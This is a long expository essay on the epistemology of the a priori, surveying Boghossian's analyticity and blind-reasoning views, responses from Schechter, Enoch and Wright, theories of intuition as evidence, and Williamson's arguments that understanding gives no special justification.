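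To add that line justifiably, she has to understand the inference. But according to Boghossian, the inference is epistemically analytic, so anyone who understands it well enough to add the fourth line already has the warrant the argument was supposed to give her. Ebert calls this a failure of transmission of warrant. This differs from using a rule of logic to prove that the same rule is valid, since the template proves something about "and" by reasoning with "if".

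Boghossian might reply that understanding only makes a warrant available, and that the argument lets the speaker possess it. Ebert answers that understanding would then do too little, since a person who merely had a warrant available would not yet be justified. Boghossian's reply still has some force, because people often have good grounds for a conclusion before they work out an argument for it, and the argument can improve the belief. But if the template only helps a speaker use a warrant that she gets from understanding, we still need to know how understanding provides that warrant.

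By 2003 Boghossian himself had concluded that the template could not be fundamental. A speaker has to reason with it, so it cannot explain why she is entitled to reason in that way. It also relies on the truism that connects meaning with truth, so it cannot explain how she knows that truism. And any definition of "and", like Warren's conventions, must be implicit in how people use the word. Their use might show that they must *hold* certain sentences true to mean what they do, but it does not follow that those sentences *are* true.

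### Blind reasoning

Boghossian's other route does not require the thinker to argue for anything. In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 symposium with Williamson, he imagines learning from a schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. A calendar shows that today is the 20th, and he concludes that she is playing there today. He has used modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". The schedule and the calendar justify his premises, but what justifies his inference from them to the conclusion?

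A simple externalist answers that the inference only has to be valid, whether or not the thinker has any idea that it is. Boghossian's counterexample uses Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who had never heard of Wiles's proof could infer, just from the fact that some numbers meet the theorem's conditions, that they do not satisfy its equation. She would never go wrong, but she would have no justification for her conclusion. The externalist might limit the answer to simple inferences. Boghossian replies that "simple" can only mean that the validity is easy to see, and in that case the thinker is justified because she can see it. He thinks the externalist overlooks responsibility. BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. His clairvoyant belief that the President is in New York is reliable but irresponsible.

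A simple internalist requires the thinker to be able to know, by reflection alone, that her premises give her a good reason for her conclusion. It is hard to see how she could. BonJour thinks that we have rational insight, a direct grasp of why a conclusion must follow, but Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what such an insight consists in. Even if she had one, she would have to apply it. Suppose she knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this in the Argerich case, she has to reason that if an inference has that form it is valid, that this one does, and that it is therefore valid. This is an inference by modus ponens, so she must already be entitled to use the rule. Lewis Carroll pointed out a similar circle in 1895.

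Crispin Wright suggested, on the internalist's behalf, that seeing that an inference is valid may justify a person in drawing the conclusion directly, as seeing the sky justifies her in believing that it is blue. Boghossian instead compares drawing the conclusion to seeing dark clouds and believing that it will rain. That belief goes so far beyond what she sees that she must be inferring it.

So some inferences must justify their conclusions even though the thinker cannot say, or know by reflection, why they are good. Boghossian calls them blind, after Wittgenstein's remark about following a rule blindly. But Norman's belief is blind too, so Boghossian must explain what makes some blind inferences blameless. Gilbert Harman would say that we may keep using the methods we start with until they lead to incoherence. Boghossian objects that we cannot tell what is incoherent without already relying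 on some rules of logic.

Boghossian's own explanation returns to concepts. Suppose that nobody can have thoughts with *if* in them unless she is willing to reason by modus ponens. Then she could not have checked beforehand that modus ponens is a good rule, because she could not have had the thoughts the rule is about without the concept. It seems unfair to blame her for not having checked. To handle cases like "boche", Boghossian limits the bridge principle to concepts that are not defective. Roughly, he thinks a concept is defective if having it commits a person to a claim about the world that she could have left open. The concept *if* is not defective in this way, because a more cautious version of it would have to be stated as "if there is something that these rules describe, then ...", which already uses *if*.

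On this theory, understanding directly justifies only a few basic rules and beliefs, from which a person can derive the rest. Boghossian thinks the implicit-definition template can then explain how we know that vixens are female foxes. Logic and definitions can also explain how we know truths that pass Frege's test, such as that squares have four sides.

### Whether meaning explains the entitlement

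Schechter and Enoch agree that we can reason by modus ponens without first justifying the rule, but they don't think that the concept *if* explains why. Boghossian's explanation assumes that we should not close off questions we could leave open, that people are not to blame for what they could not have avoided, and that blameless reasoning is justified. None of these principles is about concepts. On Schechter and Enoch's reading, the principles fundamentally explain why the reasoning is justified, and the facts about *if* only show how they apply to modus ponens.

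Schechter and Enoch also want an explanation that covers other basic ways of forming beliefs. We rely on memory and accept the best explanation of what we observe, but we cannot justify these habits without relying on them. Yet a person could have the concept *explanation* without being inclined to believe the best one, and a small child can rely on her memory before she has a concept of the past. Boghossian later denied that a priori justification must have a single source, because philosophers define the a priori only as what is not empirical. That seems reasonable, but it does not fully answer Schechter and Enoch, who are asking about memory and perception as well as logic. It would be odd, though not impossible, for each basic method to be justified for an unrelated reason.

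Schechter and Enoch also object that Boghossian's account does not explain why a thinker is sometimes obliged, and not just permitted, to draw a conclusion. Suppose a doctor believes that her patient is allergic to penicillin, and that if he is, the drug could kill him. She ought to conclude that it could kill him. Boghossian's account allows her to draw this conclusion, but it leaves open whether she would do anything wrong in failing to draw it. A defender could add that having the concept *if* consists partly in being required to reason with it in certain ways. Schechter and Enoch reply that this comes close to assuming what we wanted to explain.

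Their alternative is pragmatic. We are rationally required to engage in some projects, such as explaining the world and deciding what to do. We are justified in using a basic method if we need it to succeed in such a project, and we could hardly explain or decide anything without modus ponens. On this theory, too, a person needs no evidence that modus ponens is valid before she uses it. The theory is less able to justify the belief about squares, since people could explain and decide a great deal without the concept of a square. It fits better with the idea that we derive that belief from a definition by logic.

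### Being blameless and having a reason

A person under hypnosis may come to believe that her neighbour is a spy. She is not to blame for the belief, but she has no reason to think it is true. In *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, a review of the debate between Boghossian and Williamson, Wright (2023) makes a related criticism of blind reasoning. The schedule and the calendar give Boghossian evidence that Argerich is playing, but we wanted to understand how his inference passes the support of the premises to the conclusion. Showing that he does not reason irresponsibly does not explain this.

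Wright raises two other worries. First, young children seem able to extend their knowledge by inference, and so does the dog in a story of the ancient philosopher Chrysippus, which works out its prey's path by ruling out the others. If the dog lacks the concept *or*, the concept cannot explain why its reasoning is blameless. Second, once we know that some concepts are defective, we may wonder why a responsible thinker does not have to check her own. Wright does not claim that these questions have no good answers.

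Wright also suggests a way to improve the bridge principle. Williamson denies that there are understanding–assent links, citing experts who reject basic rules of logic. Wright grants that a person can understand a concept without being disposed to use it in the standard way. But he holds that people who share a language ought by default to use its words in accordance with the concepts they express, and that anyone who declines to do so needs a reason. This connects concepts with blamelessness even if Williamson is right about the experts, but it does not show that what we infer is likely to be true.

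Wright had earlier defended a different right to accept things without evidence, in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). It applies to what he calls cornerstones. A proposition is a cornerstone for some area of thought if, without a warrant for it, we could not rationally claim to have a warrant for any belief in that area. One cornerstone for many of our beliefs about the world is that we are not in the middle of a long, coherent dream. If someone tests whether she is dreaming, the result is no better than her reasons for thinking that she really did the test and did not dream it. So it seems that she cannot get evidence that she is awake unless she already has a warrant for believing it.

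Sceptics conclude that she has no warrant at all. Wright replies that the argument shows only that she cannot get *evidence*. She may still have an entitlement, which for Wright requires no evidence, empirical or a priori. In a 1985 lecture he had suggested that some cornerstones need no evidence because they do not state facts, a view much like Ayer's of analytic statements. By 2004 he no longer relied on that suggestion, so on his later view a person can be entitled to accept a factual claim without evidence.

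If Wright is correct, a demand for evidence can be out of place even when there is a fact of the matter. But his entitlements do not come from understanding concepts. A person can seriously wonder whether she is dreaming without misunderstanding the suggestion that she is. Wright also concedes that our right to accept cornerstones is "unsupported by evidence for their truth". His theory therefore does not explain how understanding could give someone a reason to think that squares have four sides.

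### How Boghossian's view changed

Boghossian proposed the implicit-definition template in the 1990s, and in 2003 he gave blind reasoning the more fundamental role. His paper *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) gave him a reason to doubt the constitutive account as a whole. He argues there that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it for that reason. A depressed man's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause him to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world, but he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

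Inference in this sense is something people do with thoughts that already have content. Boghossian concludes that the content of "and" must explain its role in inference, not the other way round. If he is right, conceptual-role semantics has the order of explanation backwards, and the constitutive account loses its starting point. A defender could say that concepts and inferences arise together from some more primitive handling of symbols, but Boghossian thinks that idea is not easy to develop plausibly.

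In his *Postscript*, written about twenty years after the original papers, Boghossian says that a different objection turned him decisively against the account. Introspection does not in general show people which dispositions make up their concepts, so they could not tell which of their beliefs the bridge principle justifies. He thinks a person's justification should not be hidden from her in this way, and adds that he would otherwise be a reliabilist. But his earlier case for blind reasoning was that some inferences justify their conclusions even though the thinker cannot know anything about why they do. A defender of the constitutive account could therefore use that argument against his later one. If he now requires every justification to be open to reflection, he needs an answer to the circularity he found in simple internalism.

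In 2020 Boghossian still held that understanding can justify beliefs. He still defends the claim that anyone who has the concept *and* must find the step from "A and B" to A primitively compelling. But he no longer thinks that such dispositions, or understanding in general, can explain all a priori justification. For many propositions he now prefers a basis account, and for others he appeals to intuitions.

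### What the thinker can ignore

If the constitutive account is correct, a person who infers A from "A and B" needs no evidence that the inference is good. Her willingness to make it is not based on anything, because it is part of her grasp of the concept of conjunction. The account is less convincing for a boy who believes that squares have four sides only because a friend told him that all shapes do. If he understands what a square is, he is entitled to the belief, but he does not hold it because of that understanding, so it still matters what his belief is based on.

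A thinker also does not need to know which of her dispositions belong to her concepts, but a philosopher who claims that a particular belief has this special standing does. This makes the question of origin much harder to answer for *knowledge* than for *and*. The question of soundness remains, because the bridge principle holds only for concepts that are not defective. A person can be entitled to a belief without having asked whether her concept is defective, but if it is, understanding it does not entitle her to any belief.

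## The view that understanding makes intuitions good evidence

Some philosophers think that beliefs need evidence and that intuitions can provide it. If someone asks why we think Smith doesn't know that the successful applicant has ten coins in his pocket, they think we can reasonably answer that it strikes us that way and that we understand what knowledge is. Our understanding of the concept makes the intuition trustworthy, much as a witness's good eyesight makes her report trustworthy. A review of Elijah Chudnoff's book *Intuition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this approach with the older and now less popular view that the mind perceives abstract truths directly.

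### How understanding could make intuitions reliable

Hardly anyone learns a first language from definitions. As Ludwig explains in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments* (2007), we learn to apply words to the things around us and to reason with them, and we find out which of our mistakes other people treat as mistakes about language. We end up with a skill at applying concepts, which we can have without being able to state the conditions under which a concept applies, so philosophers can learn something by analysing a concept they already have. A thought experiment exercises the skill on a new case. Someone who hears the story about Smith has to say whether he knows, relying only on her grasp of the concepts. She may also answer that the story leaves the matter open, or that the question assumes something false. Since the question is about Smith and not the word "know", a good answer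 tells us something about knowledge.

On Ludwig's narrow definition, an intuition is a judgment that comes solely from conceptual competence. If competence is an ability to judge correctly, an intuition can't be false, since a false judgment would show that something else had interfered. But this does not help a person decide whether to trust her verdict on Smith. A verdict that comes from haste or from a textbook may feel exactly the same as an intuition, so she still has to work out whether hers is one.

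Ludwig can reply that a thinker need not settle whether her judgment comes from competence alone. He holds that we can know a conceptual truth without knowing that it is one, and he compares such knowledge with memory. Someone who remembers where she parked knows where her car is, even if she can't prove that she is remembering and not guessing. This seems right about a single thinker, but it helps less when two philosophers reach opposite verdicts or a survey shows that people disagree, since each side can attribute its own answer to competence alone.

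Ernest Sosa leaves more room for mistakes. On the definition that Chudnoff quotes in *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?* (2012), a person rationally intuits something when she feels drawn to accept it and a competence explains why. The competence is an ability to tell true from false among propositions she understands well enough, in some field where the truths are necessary. She must not rely on perception, memory, testimony or inference, beyond what she needed to understand the propositions. Such a competence can be reliable without being perfect.

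George Bealer ties understanding to truth more tightly. He imagines a woman who starts to use the word "multigon" for pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, and who has never considered whether a triangle could be one. Suppose she has a definite concept, either of any closed figure with straight sides or of one with at least five. Bealer thinks that if she understands her concept fully and is thinking clearly, it will seem to her that a triangle could be a multigon if and only if her concept is the broader one. For Bealer, having a concept in this full sense, which he calls possessing it determinately, partly consists in having intuitions that track the truth about it. So it is no accident that a person's intuitions are reliable when she has the concept in this way, though she may find it hard to tell whether she has it in this way.

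Alvin Goldman makes the more modest claim that a person's intuitions about cases are evidence of what is in her own concept, because a concept tends to cause intuitions that fit it. This causal link is not mysterious, and a psychologist could use the evidence as well as the person herself. But it is primarily evidence about a concept, whereas Gettier wanted to tell us about knowledge. Someone who has the concept expressed by the slur "boche" may have intuitions that fit it perfectly, but they would teach us nothing about Germans.

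### Working out a truth from what one understands

Boghossian's basis account describes in more detail how understanding can give a person a ground for belief. One of his examples is the proposition that all quadrilaterals have four interior angles. The usual definition of a quadrilateral mentions four line segments joined end to end in a closed figure, but not angles. So a child could understand the word without having thought about how many angles there are, and her understanding includes no disposition to accept the proposition. But she can work it out. Four segments have eight ends, which meet in pairs to form four corners, and each corner has one interior angle as long as the sides don't cross.

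Boghossian thinks the basis account and the constitutive account cannot both explain the same belief. If understanding a proposition consisted in being disposed to accept it, that understanding could not also be a good reason to accept it, because being disposed to believe something is not in general a reason to believe it.

Chudnoff has an example in which the thinker uses her imagination. Two circles of different sizes can cross at no more than two points. Most people don't infer this from the definition of a circle. They picture two circles, slide one across the other, and come to see that a third crossing is impossible. Boghossian suggests that understanding supplies the images and also allows the thinker to draw a general conclusion from them. A proof is available too. Put the centre of a circle of radius *r* at the origin and the centre of a circle of radius *s* a distance *d* along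 the *x*-axis. Any point on both circles satisfies

x² + y² = r² and (x − d)² + y² = s².

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2dx − d² = r² − s². If *d* is not zero, this fixes *x*, and the first equation then allows at most two values of *y*. If *d* is zero, the circles share a centre and never meet. So the person who used her imagination was right, though her belief rests on what she pictured, not on the algebra.

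In both examples the thinker gains some grasp of why the proposition is true. She needs no observations of quadrilaterals or circles, but we can still sensibly ask for her evidence, and she can answer by taking us through her reasoning or telling us what to picture.

### Verdicts that simply strike us as true

A person who accepts the Gettier verdict usually doesn't grasp why it is true. So how could her understanding justify the verdict when it gives her no premise to reason from?

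Sosa can say that someone who judges that Smith doesn't know is justified because her understanding makes her reliable. Boghossian can't accept this, because he thinks BonJour's clairvoyant Norman is reliable without being justified. He is an internalist, who holds that a person must be able to recognize her justification from her own point of view. The only answer he finds acceptable is that when the story prompts her understanding, it seems to her that Smith doesn't know, and this seeming is her ground. He had hoped to use understanding to explain a priori knowledge without appealing to intuitions, but he now thinks the basis account itself needs them.

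One might object that people have an unstated theory of knowledge which implies that Smith doesn't know. Boghossian replies that we would then need to know what justifies that theory, and why we should prefer it to one that philosophers had stated and defended. We don't prefer unstated theories in physics. Many people expect a bomb dropped from a moving plane to fall straight down, when it actually follows a curve in the direction the plane was travelling, but nobody revises mechanics to fit that expectation. If the Gettier verdict were only a sign of an unstated theory, it would be odd that philosophers gave up their definition of knowledge so quickly.

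This is a good challenge, but it does not show that we are right to trust the verdict. A sceptic could say that philosophers should have been slower to give up the old definition. Boghossian's argument is aimed at readers who already think that Gettier refuted that definition.

### How a seeming can be evidence without needing any

Sosa and Boghossian both use the phrase "intellectual seeming", but for Sosa a seeming is an attraction to assent. Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, objects that we can ask whether such an attraction is reasonable. If intuitions were attractions, we would have to ask what justifies them, so justification could not start with them.

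When it looks to a person as if a cat is on the bed, that appearance is not based on reasons, so it can be misleading but not unjustified. It can still give her a reason to believe that one is there, and Boghossian thinks intellectual seemings work the same way. He argues that we could not form beliefs rationally unless we could start from how things seem.

The comparison with perception also explains why intuitions are open to challenge. If we learn that the light is bad or that what looked like a cat is a cushion, its appearance no longer justifies believing that a cat is there. Similarly, an intuition can stop justifying a belief when we learn that it leads to a contradiction or that something distorted it. So even if a person needs no evidence for her starting point, counterevidence may require her to give it up.

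Much of our visual evidence is weak, though, and a mere seeming might not look strong enough to overturn a long-established theory. Boghossian answers that the important intuitions are impressions of *obvious* truth. To find a proposition obvious is to think that any competent, rational person would accept it "on no evidence at all". This explains why people give such intuitions so much weight, but it is less clear that it shows they are right to, since people have found false claims obvious, such as the claim that every property has a matching set.

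The comparison with vision is weakest on reliability. Light travels to our eyes from the things we see, but nothing travels to us from numbers or possible situations. Sosa answers that the information is already in our concepts. Boghossian objects that Sosa does not explain why we should expect to find the relevant facts there. He proposes instead that natural selection may have favoured creatures who could tell fairly reliably what follows from what, and that they could have done this by intuition. He offers this only to show that a scientific explanation is possible. The proposal is quite plausible for simple logic. Our ancestors may also have benefited from knowing which informants to believe, but it is less plausible that this made us reliable about Gettier cases.

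### Looking for the seeming

All this assumes that intellectual seemings exist. *The epistemology of thought experiments without exceptionalist ingredients* (Irikefe 2022) discusses three "intuition deniers", Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch. Williamson, who finds in himself only an inclination to believe the verdict, asks how anyone could tell whether she was in a "mysterious extra state" as well. He adds that an internalist can't simply suppose that the state exists, because if it makes no difference to a person's conscious life, it can't justify her by internalist standards.

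Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, answers that Williamson has overlooked states that we can find in ourselves only when we know what to look for. These differ from pains, which we can't help noticing, and from unconscious desires, which we know about only by inference. G. E. Moore observed that when we try to attend to a sensation of blue, we seem to see just the blue, although we can distinguish the sensation if we look carefully and know that it is there. Boghossian thinks judgments and intellectual seemings are also states of this kind.

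Boghossian takes some ordinary examples from language. Most people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" think at first that it is ungrammatical. Then they realize it means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell, and it suddenly makes sense. The words look the same throughout, so Boghossian concludes that the change is in a non-sensory impression of what the sentence means. But Williamson could call it a change in what the reader is inclined to judge.

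Boghossian also contrasts our verdict on Smith with Norman's clairvoyant belief, which comes to him out of the blue. He says we experience the verdict as a response to how the matter seems. The contrast is real, but it may have another explanation. We know that reading the story about Smith prompted our inclination, whereas Norman knows of nothing that prompted his.

Boghossian's best evidence comes from propositions that still seem true after we stop believing them, such as the principle that every property has a matching set. He thinks an inclination to believe something usually disappears when we learn that it is false, as the inclination to believe that the Müller-Lyer lines differ in length does. If so, something else must remain when the principle still seems true, and he takes it to be an intellectual seeming. Williamson thinks that the inclination remains and that he resists it because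 he knows better. Boghossian admits that a few very basic inclinations may be hard to shake, so the question is whether the inclination to believe the principle is one of them. Introspection does not seem able to settle this, because each philosopher can describe the same experience in his own terms.

### Chudnoff's curves and sets

Chudnoff agrees that intuitions can justify beliefs but doubts that understanding is the reason. If it were, a reliable psychological process should lead to the intuition from our grasp of the concepts alone. One of his counterexamples is the Jordan curve theorem, which states that every loop in a plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Most people find this obvious after a moment's thought.

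They might arrive at it by picturing a loop, seeing that it has an inside and an outside, and concluding that all loops do. But this method is unreliable. Any unbroken curve that we can picture has a definite direction at most of its points, even if it has many sharp corners, but in the nineteenth century mathematicians discovered unbroken curves that have no definite direction at any point. These are too jagged for anyone to picture. Our reasoning about the two circles was safer because, apart from overall scale, pairs of circles differ only in their relative sizes and in how far apart their centres are. We can run through all those possibilities in imagination, which we can't do for curves in general.

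People don't see that the theorem is true at a glance by unconsciously deducing it from exact definitions, even if an ordinary person somehow has these definitions in mind, as Chudnoff is willing to suppose. When the mathematician Thomas Hales wrote out a completely formal proof, it took about 20 million basic steps of logic.

His other example is the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each. A student who has learned the other standard axioms of set theory may find this one obvious too. Yet Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved between them that the other axioms, if consistent, imply neither the axiom of choice nor its negation. So if the other axioms capture the student's concept of a set, she could not have reached her intuition by deducing it from that concept.

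One could reply that the axiom of choice is part of her concept. Chudnoff answers that some early twentieth-century mathematicians accepted the other axioms but regarded this one as an open question, and then accepted it because it was so plausible. Bealer could say that anyone who finds these propositions obvious must possess the concepts determinately. Chudnoff then asks how she came to possess them determinately. If she did so only by having the intuitions, her understanding doesn't explain those intuitions.

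One could also deny that the intuitions justify anything. Chudnoff calls this desperate in the case of the Jordan curve theorem, but it isn't so unreasonable. Someone who would be just as confident that all unbroken curves have a direction at most points may not be entitled to much confidence about loops. Chudnoff says that a person who learns about the jagged curves can still appreciate that jagged loops have an inside and an outside, without being able to picture them. It's hard to tell whether she really appreciates this or is extending to all loops what she knows about the ones she can draw.

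The defender's easiest reply is to limit the theory to philosophical intuitions. Chudnoff objects that mathematics would then need a separate theory. This would not trouble Boghossian, who thinks that a priori justification can have more than one source and that understanding cannot explain all of it, with moral principles as his main exception. On Manning's description, Chudnoff himself thinks that when intuition gives us knowledge, it presents us with the parts of abstract reality that make our judgments true. This view treats intuition as almost literally a kind of perception, and it brings back the special faculty that appeals to understanding were meant to replace.

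### Teixeira on whether understanding explains anything

The main attraction of appealing to understanding is that everybody agrees people have it, whereas a faculty of rational intuition sounds mysterious. Teixeira (2023), in *Abducting the a priori*, argues that this advantage is an illusion. Understanding the sentence "Grass is green" tells us that it means that grass is green, but we need to look at some grass to know that it is. Likewise, understanding "Nothing can be red and green all over at the same time" tells us what it means, but we also have to know that nothing *can* be both. Understanding might be enough if the meaning made the sentence true, but Boghossian and most other defenders of the view deny that meaning can make a sentence true. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis had raised the same difficulty in 2001. Teixeira quotes John Bengson, who says that appealing to understanding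 does little more than "pass the buck".

Teixeira gives the example of someone who has just read about Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics seems to describe as neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. Asked whether the cat is either alive or not alive, this person may have no answer, though she readily agrees that grass is either green or not green. She understands "or" and "not" equally well in both sentences. Teixeira concludes that, beyond understanding the sentence about grass, she has some awareness that it is true, and that what she has read blocks such awareness with the cat. A defender could reply that understanding gives her good grounds in both cases, but she fails to recognize them with the cat. Boghossian says much the same about experts who reject a conceptual truth.

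Other defenders use a broader notion of understanding. Magdalena and Brendan Balcerak Jackson treat it as a set of abilities, including the ability to sort real and imagined cases. By sorting many cases, a person might notice that everyone who knows something also believes it, and come to accept that knowledge requires belief. Teixeira (2018), in *Meaning, Understanding, and A Priori Knowledge*, objects that if understanding includes imagination, reflection and reasoning, the theory is "rationalism in disguise". She thinks that grasping the concepts only enables us to consider the question, and that other abilities justify the answer. In her 2023 paper she points out that the same method could lead someone to conclude that all bachelors have hearts, which nobody knows a priori.

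The parallel is not exact, because considering imagined people as well as real ones gives different results in the two cases. We can easily imagine a man who lives with a mechanical pump in place of his heart, and we can tell from our grasp of the concept of a bachelor that he could still be one. It is harder to imagine someone who knows something without believing it, although some philosophers think they have found such a case. Understanding does seem to contribute to this difference, but Teixeira can still ask how it lets us know what is true of an imagined person when it doesn't let us know whether grass is green.

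Teixeira still wants to use the word "understanding". In *Is Understanding a Source of Epistemic Justification?*, a lecture she gave in Lisbon in June 2026, she distinguished semantic understanding, which justifies beliefs about what sentences mean, from rational understanding, which she thinks is the source of most a priori knowledge. She had earlier used an example from Peter Markie that illustrates the difference. Two people may know equally well what "237/148 is greater than 425/266" means, while only one of them understands fractions deeply enough to see that it is true.

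If the Gettier verdict is like the claim about fractions, a person's intuition that Smith doesn't know could still be excellent evidence. But she could no longer defend it just by saying that she knows what "knowledge" means. Other people know what it means as well as she does, and some of them may lack the deeper understanding or have more of it.

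## The view that understanding gives no special justification

If knowing what "knowledge" means does not show us that Smith lacks it, perhaps understanding never justifies a belief by itself. Timothy Williamson has defended this position for more than twenty years. He thinks that understanding a proposition lets a person consider it, and that she then decides whether to accept it using the same abilities that tell her whether a picture is crooked or a colleague is unhappy. So we can question her grounds for accepting the Gettier verdict, or even that squares have four sides, just as we can for her other beliefs.

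### Understanding as taking part in a practice

On a constitutive account, people who share a concept are all disposed to accept certain propositions. Williamson denies in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that there are any such propositions, so he has to explain how people who disagree widely can still mean the same thing by a word. He answers that their uses of it belong to a single practice, held together mainly by causal connections. An acorn and an oak look nothing alike, but they are stages of one tree because one grew from the other. Similarly, people who learn a word from one another and correct one another's use of it can all mean the same thing by it, even if there is no sentence they all accept.

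Burge's patient thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh. Because he takes part in the practice of using "arthritis", he has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other disease, and a doctor can correct him. Someone who got nearly everything wrong would not be taking part, but a speaker can be wrong on any one point and still take part, just as a club member can miss any one meeting but not all of them. Since Boghossian discounts partial understanding like the patient's, Williamson relies mainly on examples of experts, whose mastery is hard to dispute.

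Even if Williamson is right about assent, understanding might still involve knowledge of some kind. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, distinguish three types of theory that treat understanding as epistemic, and argue that he refutes only the most demanding.

### The evidence that Smith does not know

Williamson (2004) argues in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* that what philosophers call intuitions are just applications of our ordinary capacities for judgment. We judge every day whether people know things, such as whether a neighbour knows that her car has a flat tyre. To judge the case of Smith, we also have to suppose that a story is true and work out what else would be true, but we do that whenever we plan a journey. Williamson thinks we call a judgment an intuition when we have a special kind of doubt in mind. For example, hardly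 anyone would call the belief that there are mountains an intuition unless a metaphysician had claimed that there are only particles arranged in the shape of mountains.

Calling a belief an intuition gives us no reason to doubt it. The blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) quotes a remark from Williamson's book that some judgments are objectionable, but that a proposition does not become doubtful just because someone has judged it true. A reader replied that intuition is a way of reaching judgments, and that we have good reason to think it is unreliable. This would be a good reply if intuition were a separate method, but Williamson denies that it is.

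Suppose a critic insists that Smith does know. Williamson thinks it is a mistake to fall back on the claim that it *seems* to most of us that Smith doesn't know, even though the critic will grant it. He thinks people make the same mistake when they argue with a sceptic about the senses. A woman says that it is raining, and the sceptic answers that she may be dreaming. If she retreats to the claim that it looks to her as if it is raining, she then needs an argument from how things look to what the weather is, and the sceptic will challenge any argument she gives.

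The Smith case works the same way. "Smith has a justified true belief but does not know" contradicts the old definition of knowledge. "Most people are inclined to judge that Smith does not know" is consistent with it, because most people could be wrong. To get from these inclinations to a conclusion about knowledge, we would have to show that they are usually correct, and it is hard to see how we could do this without trusting some of them. Williamson therefore says that our evidence against the definition is that Smith does not know. This won't persuade the critic, but people often have evidence that someone else refuses to accept.

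Williamson blames the retreat on the ideal that we should always be able to identify our evidence without controversy, which nobody can meet. Evidence about our own minds does not meet it, since philosophers disagree about what they find there. In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, he reports that when a car seems to be coming towards him, he can find a disposition to believe that it is, but no separate visual impression of the kind Boghossian describes. But his argument does not answer every critic of intuitions. Jonathan Weinberg points out in *On Doing Better, Experimental-Style* that researchers who use experiments to challenge appeals to intuition are not traditional sceptics, because they aim to improve philosophical methods.

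Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. If she knows that squares have four sides, that fact is therefore part of her evidence, and she can cite the fact itself when asked what supports it. This answers the question but tells us very little, because it doesn't explain how she knows. Yuri Cath argues in *Evidence and Intuition* (2012) that philosophers can accept this theory and still count intuitions as evidence. That seems right, since a person can know that the verdict on Smith strikes her as true, and this fact would then be part of her evidence along with the verdict.

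The dispute about evidence also affects whether armchair knowledge differs importantly from other knowledge. When Mary adds two numbers, we may want to say that her evidence consists of facts about arithmetic, and that calculating only gives her access to them. Williamson replies that, by the same reasoning, the evidence of the scientists who concluded that a comet or asteroid had hit the Earth consisted of facts about carbon atoms in sediment, and looking at the samples only gave them access to those facts. Observation would then play no greater part in geology than calculation does in arithmetic. Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, agrees that this is a danger and concludes that mental states, such as visual experiences, are what justify beliefs.

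### Norman and the red books

Williamson's best-known argument against the importance of the distinction concerns a man called Norman. A teacher shows Norman samples of crimson and of other colours, and tells him which are crimson. He learns "red" separately in the same way, and nobody tells him how the two words are related. With practice and correction, he becomes very good at recognizing both colours. When someone first asks him whether all crimson things are red, he visualizes a sample of crimson, applies the skill he would use on something in front of him, and judges that the imagined sample is red. He does not look at any crimson things or remember any particular one. Williamson thinks that because Norman is skilful and the circumstances are normal, he now knows that all crimson things are red.

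Norman has also learned to recognize recent volumes of *Who's Who*, an annual directory of prominent people, by reading the title. When asked whether they are all red, he visualizes one and judges that they are. Williamson argues that Norman can gain knowledge in this way too. Philosophers would call his belief about crimson a priori and his belief about the books empirical, yet he reached both in almost exactly the same way. Williamson accepts that people can learn the distinction from examples and apply it consistently, but thinks that it explains little. *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* (Williamson 2024) compares it to the distinction between red bicycles and all other bicycles, which is real, but painting a red bicycle green moves it from one class to the other without changing anything important.

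He adds a second character, Norbert, who has learned both colour words and usually applies them correctly but has had less practice. Norbert can't imagine crimson well enough to form a view on whether crimson things are red. Yet he has the concepts *crimson* and *red*, so he understands the same proposition as Norman. Norman's additional experience must therefore have done more than give him the concepts, even though he does not use any of it as evidence, so Norman's belief that crimson things are red does not come from understanding alone. A defender of epistemic analyticity could say that Norman simply understands the words better. But if understanding includes a practised visual imagination, it no longer explains knowledge as simply as it was supposed to.

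One could also accept Williamson's description and, as Melis and Wright consider doing in *Williamsonian Scepticism about the A Priori*, add a third category for beliefs that depend on imagination as well as understanding but not on evidence from experience. However, Norman's belief about *Who's Who* would qualify, and nobody should think that we can know the colour of a directory a priori. Alternatively, we could say that Norman remembers what crimson things look like, so both of his beliefs are empirical. But then a person who finds out that a cube has twelve edges by counting them in her imagination may also be relying on memory, and very little a priori knowledge would remain.

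### From one sample to all of them

Boghossian doubts that Norman learns anything about the books. We would not think that seeing one red volume justified him in believing that all of them were red, so it would be odd if imagining one did. If he imagines a Volkswagen Beetle that happens to be red, he can't conclude that all Beetles are red, whether he knows that they come in many colours or has no opinion about it. And if he remembers that the taxis in London were all the same dark colour, but not whether it was black, brown or navy blue, he won't find out by imagining one.

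To learn about all the books, Norman needs reason to believe that they have a typical colour and that the volume he imagines has it. Boghossian thinks that if Norman has such reason, he is really remembering what the books look like, just as we can remember what frogs look like without recalling any particular frog. The belief about crimson requires similar assumptions, that all shades of crimson belong to one broader colour and that the imagined shade is representative in this respect. But the two cases still differ, because Norman could learn about the books only from experience, whereas people would normally know the facts about crimson without it.

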